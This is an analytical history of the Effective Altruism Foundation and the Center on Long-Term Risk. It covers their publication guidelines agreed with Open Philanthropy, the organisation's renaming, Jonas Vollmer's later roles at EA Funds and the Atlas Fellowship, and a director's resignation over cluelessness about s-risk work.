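Open Philanthropy told Knutsson that it had nothing to add to its page about the grant. He pointed out that both organisations professed openness, which was a fair complaint. Either of them could have denied in a sentence that the grant had a hidden condition, though their silence doesn't prove that it had one.

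The essay was discussed on the EA Forum in a thread dated 17 October, *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them* (GreaterWrong, 2019, a mirror of the forum). Most commenters were critical of Knutsson. Peter Hurford, whom MacAskill had profiled in a book, found it "very reasonable" to have guidelines against encouraging people to end the world. He also criticised Knutsson for not checking his claims or giving the people he accused a chance to respond. Knutsson later conceded that this was a fair objection, but said that he lacked the time and feared for his safety. However, Hurford defended only the part of the guidelines that Knutsson mostly accepted. Knutsson objected to discouraging a philosophical position, and to doing so in private, but not to warning authors about violent extremists.

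### Was the exchange lopsided?

One reader raised a different objection in the comments on the Effective Altruism Foundation's plan for 2020. The reader welcomed Beckstead's guidelines but thought EAF had given up more than it received. People who give happiness and suffering equal weight already have reason to care about s-risks, so mentioning those risks is a small concession for them. Suffering-focused writers, however, had to cite arguments against their own values and tone down their criticism of rival views. The reader accepted that s-risk research might still benefit from the exchange, but thought it could be a loss for anyone who wanted to promote suffering-focused ethics itself.

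EAF replied that the two documents were fairly similar, since both recommended mentioning moral uncertainty and the arguments that matter to the other side. It thought balanced writing would persuade more people in the effective altruism movement, but was less sure about people outside it. It also said feedback from community members had been largely positive.

| | EAF's guidelines | Beckstead's guidelines |
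|---|---|---|
| Opposing values | Include some of the best arguments against your own view | Point out assumptions that the other side may reject |
| The future as a whole | Preferably don't mention how it could be bad overall | Acknowledge that it could be very bad even without extinction |
| The other side's literature | Consider citing it | Read it |
| Moral uncertainty | Consider emphasising it when discussing values | Mention it to counter extremism |
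| Withholding a text | Reconsider publishing if its core ideas are risky | No such request |
| Limits | Honesty comes first | Truth comes first, and don't cite work that doesn't deserve it |

The reader was largely right about the texts. Both sides had to mention moral uncertainty, as EAF said, but only suffering-focused writers had to present the best case against their own position or consider leaving work unpublished. Beckstead did ask for one real concession on values, which the reader's first comments overlooked. He asked writers to admit that the case for preventing extinction assumes that future lives will be good. That admission shows readers where they could disagree, but it is a smaller request than asking writers to present the opposing case.

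The difference in risk could justify some of the imbalance, because a pessimist who turns violent has a reason to cause extinction, while most people who expect a good future have a strong reason to prevent it. Knutsson's replacement argument weakens this defence, since some optimists could also have a reason to kill everyone. Beckstead partly covered that case by warning against naive consequentialism and suggesting articles on moral uncertainty and cooperation.

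After EAF published the documents, the reader still saw a difference but granted that the arrangement might be fair. The reader then asked whether the guidelines discouraged arguing that other causes matter more than extinction risk. EAF answered that such arguments seemed fine, but it was more wary of advocacy for voluntary human extinction, which it thought might inspire riskier writing, depending on the framing and context.

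### Late publication and postponed reviews

EAF made both documents public in December 2019. In the plan for 2020, Vollmer admitted that EAF had not sought feedback systematically enough, which left some people in its network dissatisfied, and that it should have published the full guidelines sooner. This admission weakens EAF's claim that feedback was largely positive.

EAF promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020 and, in the worst case, to drop them. Vollmer left in June of that year. EAF's successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, postponed the evaluation by a few months, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. It did not complete the evaluation in 2021 either. After talking to staff at Open Philanthropy, it extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. It had put fewer resources into the project than it wanted, so it planned a more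 thorough effort for 2022. It still thought that drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful, and left much of its research unpublished for that reason. There appears to be no public account of what the evaluation found or whether the commitment continued after 2022.

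## The new name, Vollmer's departure and his later work, 2020–2026

By early 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation's name no longer fit its work. It had chosen the name to coordinate effective altruists in the German-speaking countries, and had since handed that work to others. On 6 March 2020 it announced that it would stop using the EAF brand and that its research project, FRI, would become the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). The legal entities kept the old name to save effort.

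Vollmer wrote the announcement on behalf of the whole organisation. Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) called the name "Foundational Research Institute" confusing and grandiose for such a small group. British law protects the word "institute". The word also suggested that the group mainly published academic papers, but it made grants, held workshops and advised people on their careers too. The EAF name was easy to confuse with that of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), especially after the move to London.

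Staff and community members collected more than 600 ideas for a new name and shortened the list in several rounds. They left "suffering" out of the name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism, and put it in the tagline and mission statement instead. The drawback is that "Center on Long-Term Risk" could equally describe an organisation that works only on preventing human extinction. A neutral name also suited Open Philanthropy's wish for more emphasis on shared goals, but the announcement mentions only the effect on academics and other outsiders.

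### What Vollmer left behind

Vollmer left the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in June 2020, three months after the announcement. CLR mentioned his departure in its review of the year but gave no reason. It was then trying out a new director, whom it did not name.

Some of the year's results clearly date from Vollmer's time. Clifton had become research director by March, and CLR was already looking for researchers. Early in the year, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann published an article on long-term risks from malevolent people in power. CLR later made malevolence its second focus area, after conflict between AI systems. This filled a gap Vollmer had identified when he listed sadism among the important topics missing from the research agenda.

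Most of the growth probably came after Vollmer left. CLR hired six people for its research team in 2020, and it credited at least four hires to its first summer research fellowship. CLR received 67 applications for the fellowship and made 11 offers. Everyone accepted, though two people postponed their stay until 2021. He may have helped plan the programme, but the fellows' work and most of the decisions to hire them came after June.

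CLR planned to spend $1.83 million in 2021 on 13.7 full-time equivalents, nearly twice the staff in Vollmer's last annual plan, at about the same cost per person. This supports his view that the rise in cost per person before 2020 was due to London. If fixed costs had caused it, the cost per person should have fallen as the team grew.

The growth also shortened the time CLR's reserves would last. In October 2020 it had $950,000, enough for about six and a half months at the planned rate of spending, compared with more than 11 months at the 2020 rate.

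Two members of the operations staff left as well, including the chief operating officer, and Torges took over part of their work. CLR held no research workshops that year because of the pandemic. It reported that it had built capacity and made progress internally, but had published less.

### Running EA Funds

By August 2020 Vollmer was working at EA Funds, then part of CEA. He had recommended the service to donors who did not share EAF's priorities. Donors choose a fund for a broad cause, such as animal welfare or the long-term future, and the fund's managers decide which projects receive the money.

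In one of his first announcements, *The EA meta fund is now the EA infrastructure fund*, Vollmer (2020) explained that the fund had changed its name because someone claimed the old one infringed a trademark. Its purpose was still to support projects that bring people, money and knowledge to effective altruism. He also expected EA Funds to separate from CEA's management within 6 to 12 months.

In December 2020, Max Dalton and Vollmer (2020) announced that EA Funds would operate independently of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) under Vollmer. The fundraising organisation Giving What We Can became independent at the same time. CEA remained the legal entity behind EA Funds, so the change affected management more than legal status.

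In March 2021, EA Funds announced new teams for three of its four funds. The previous managers, all volunteers, no longer had enough time for the record number of applications. EA Funds invited candidates privately, and 66 new people applied. They assessed a sample grant and proposed projects that a fund could help start, and in most cases at least two people graded the work without knowing whose it was. A committee of Vollmer, Nick Beckstead, Claire Zabel and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the two-year appointments. Beckstead and Zabel had also handled Open Philanthropy's grant to EAF in 2019.

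EA Funds defended the private search by saying that managers control large sums and see sensitive data, so it wanted people with a known record. It added that candidates recommended to it directly had done better on the anonymous tests than those suggested by other candidates or community members. Strangers couldn't apply, so this comparison doesn't show how they would have done.

A reader objected that everyone on the Infrastructure Fund seemed closely tied to longtermism, although the fund supports the whole movement. EA Funds agreed that it needed a wider range of views. It said it had received many more strong applications from longtermists and had brought in a guest manager who worked on present-day problems. The fund's leadership was also narrow because Vollmer was its interim chair and Max Daniel, one of its three managers, had led research at EAF and was still on CLR's board.

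According to his list of forum posts, Vollmer announced in June 2021 that people could now apply to the Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund at any time. This was the last change of the period that he announced himself.

### A new name for effective altruism?

The day after announcing the new managers, Vollmer argued in *Some quick notes on "effective altruism"* (2021) that the movement's name sounds arrogant. In his view, people who call themselves altruists seem to claim moral superiority, and "effective" implies that others are ineffective. During the Zurich campaign, city officials had asked him, unprompted, why he considered them ineffective.

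He also thought the name sounded too much like an identity, making it hard to agree with some of the ideas without seeming to join a group. About half of the participants at a 2019 meeting of the movement's leaders did not call themselves effective altruists. If the name put off skilled professionals and policymakers, it could limit the movement's growth. He suggested that organisations might emphasise their specific ideas and causes instead, and was interested in renaming EA Funds. More tentatively, he said he would be excited about a new name for the whole movement, perhaps the "global priorities community". He warned that all this rested on intuition and anecdotes.

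Most of the discussion was about that example, "global priorities". Ryan Carey liked the name because it directs attention to large problems and away from the virtues of individuals. Oliver Habryka, who said he had considered and rejected the same name in 2015, expected it to attract people who want power, and Vollmer agreed that this was a danger. Richard Ngo thought it would sound just as arrogant for a group of students to announce the world's priorities. David Moss pointed out that calling some causes priorities implies that other people's causes are not, and Stefan Schubert suspected that critics disliked the ideas more than the words.

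Max Dalton of CEA reported that in a small survey of American college students, those who had never heard of effective altruism rated the term above 4 out of 5 on average. This is evidence against Vollmer's worry, but CEA did not test any other names, and college students are only part of the audience he had in mind. Respondents were also rating the term "effective altruism", while much of his complaint was about people calling themselves effective altruists. One commenter suggested asking separately what people think of someone who does that.

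Vollmer said he had spent about three minutes thinking of alternatives. He recalled how many ideas CLR had gone through and wanted more than ten workable names before anyone compared them. When another forum post presented him as an advocate of "global priorities", he objected that his main recommendation had been to consider using the EA brand less. He believed the movement could change its name if an organisation took charge of the process, but thought other projects probably deserved the effort more.

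### The Atlas Fellowship

In April 2022 Vollmer, Ashley Lin and Sydney Von Arx launched the Atlas Fellowship for talented high school students from around the world. *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022) announced a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme for about 100 of them. The founders argued that many gifted teenagers spend their free time trying to impress universities, and that money and good company would let them start on important problems sooner.

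Open Philanthropy gave $5 million through CEA, as part of its work to get more people working to reduce global catastrophic risks. According to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* page, another $5 million came from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Atlas ran five 11-day programmes in 2022, in Berkeley and near Oxford, for 111 fellows from 18 countries. They discussed subjects including probability, markets, global poverty and the risks of advanced AI. In anonymous surveys, they rated the programme 9 out of 10, at the end and again several months later. The typical fellow reported using the reasoning techniques about once a week, up from about once a month before the programme. More than 80% answered, so the results don't reflect only a few enthusiasts. But the fellows were judging their own habits, and Atlas did not compare them with similar students who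 had not attended.

The scholarships drew more criticism than the teaching. After Open Philanthropy gave another $1.8 million in December 2022, a forum user whom Atlas had rejected estimated the full cost at $80,000–90,000 per fellow. The critic pointed out that two older summer programmes, SPARC and ESPR, attracted talented students without such scholarships, and suspected that $25,000 would have attracted most of the same applicants. Some fellows reportedly came from families that could easily pay for university. The critic also doubted that a programme which recruited through science and mathematics olympiads was finding talent that others had missed.

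Several people defended the scholarship money. One fellow whose parents could afford university wrote that the scholarship let them consider a year of possibly unpaid work abroad, which their parents probably would not have funded. Another commenter compared Atlas with the Thiel Fellowship, which gives young people $100,000 to pursue their own projects. Others replied that a promising young person with a specific plan could already apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, and asked why Atlas restricted the money to educational and professional expenses if the point was to give students freedom.

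The critics had the better case on the size of the scholarship. Atlas could have set aside a smaller sum for fellows who had a plan or needed the money, and kept the summer programme, which the fellows valued highly. In 2023 it cut the scholarship to $10,000. The criticism may have prompted this, but Atlas was also less likely to get new money, because FTX had gone bankrupt in November 2022 after misusing its customers' deposits.

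Vollmer defended accepting money from FTX. In forum comments, he wrote that the bankruptcy had been hard to anticipate, despite warning signs, and that taking the money was "the right judgment call ex ante". He put the usual rate of fraud among companies at 1–2% and asked whether charities should therefore refuse donations from start-ups. This is a good argument against refusing money from companies in general, but it is weak for a company that has already shown warning signs. He considered it vastly worse to defraud customers, who don't share in the gains from risky bets, than professional investors who know the risks.

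Open Philanthropy later gave Atlas a third grant, of $2 million, which brought its total to $8.8 million. Vollmer nevertheless closed the programme that November. In the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), he gave three reasons. He had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year but no longer expected to raise enough money to do so. The programme had helped fellows pursue ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped. He and other staff also thought they could do more good by working on AI safety, given how quickly AI was advancing.

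### Back to AI, and to old colleagues

Vollmer had kept some ties with CLR throughout this time. He remained a manager of its grantmaking fund until Torges replaced him in 2021. In December 2021 he took over Althaus's seat on CLR's board, which decides on the organisation's leadership and structure.

He also belongs to both the board and the management of Macroscopic Ventures, a non-profit association in Basel, according to OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures*, which reproduces Swiss register data from June 2026. The president is Ruairí Donnelly, who chaired EAF's board in 2019 and CLR's in 2021, and Althaus is vice-president. The association's purpose is to improve the quality of life of future generations, mainly through research and grants on technological risks.

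Macroscopic is probably a later name for the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a major funder of CLR. CERR described its mission in almost the same words as Macroscopic, and the people who run Macroscopic come from the same circle. In 2021, CERR gave CLR about $1.24 million, two-thirds of CLR's planned budget for that year. CLR's staff also advised CERR on its grants. If the two are the same organisation, several people who once ran or governed EAF now control one of its successor's main funders.

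Vollmer also raises money for the AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", a detailed forecast of how AI might soon surpass people. CLR had hired the project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, as a researcher in 2020. In September 2025, Vollmer reported that the project had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors, which filled most of its funding gap. The same fund had given CLR over $1.2 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum.

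### Clifton's resignation

CLR had the equivalent of about 14 full-time staff by the end of 2021. Its finances had improved, but it warned that it might face serious difficulties without CERR. Some researchers had begun to study how to make decisions under deep uncertainty, after long discussions about whether attempts to shape the distant future could accidentally do great harm.

Those discussions led Clifton to resign as executive director in 2025, after he became convinced that people are "clueless" about whether work on s-risks reduces or increases suffering overall. The three other members of CLR's conceptual research team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not.

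Cluelessness in this sense differs from ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a research project on commitment between AI systems would prevent 100 units of suffering if developers used it to make peace, and cause 100 units if they used it to make threats. Someone who gives the good outcome a 60% chance expects to prevent 20 units, and should go ahead. But suppose the evidence gives no reason to prefer 60% to 40%, or to any number in between. The expected result then lies anywhere between preventing 20 units and causing 20, and more effort may not narrow the range. Clifton had already raised this worry about commitment research in his agenda. By 2025 his doubts had become much broader and covered s-risk work as a whole, and he thought they might also apply to other attempts to improve total welfare.

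Clifton moved part-time to Polaris Ventures, a grantmaker, to lead its work on animal welfare. Helping animals also has unpredictable long-term effects, and Clifton accepted that cluelessness might undermine this work too, but he thought his views were more likely to support it than his previous work. The immediate benefits of animal welfare work are fairly clear, but that is a reason to prefer it only if those benefits count even when nobody can tell what follows from them.

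A commenter replied that the effects of most actions fade, so it is enough to consider roughly the first 100 years. If that is true, it strengthens the case for charities with immediate results more than the case for CLR. Work on s-risks could still pass the test if the decisive conflicts between AI systems come within a century, but it would still be unclear whether the research makes those conflicts better or worse.

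Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook as managing director and Mia Taylor as interim research director, had both come to CLR through its summer fellowship. They took his argument seriously and added that, because s-risks are unlikely in absolute terms, small side effects of the work could outweigh its benefits. They remained convinced that CLR should continue, but did not explain in their announcement how it could tell whether its work helps. They planned to rethink CLR's strategy in light of these doubts and recent progress in AI. Taylor gave herself four months to explore other options before deciding whether to stay.
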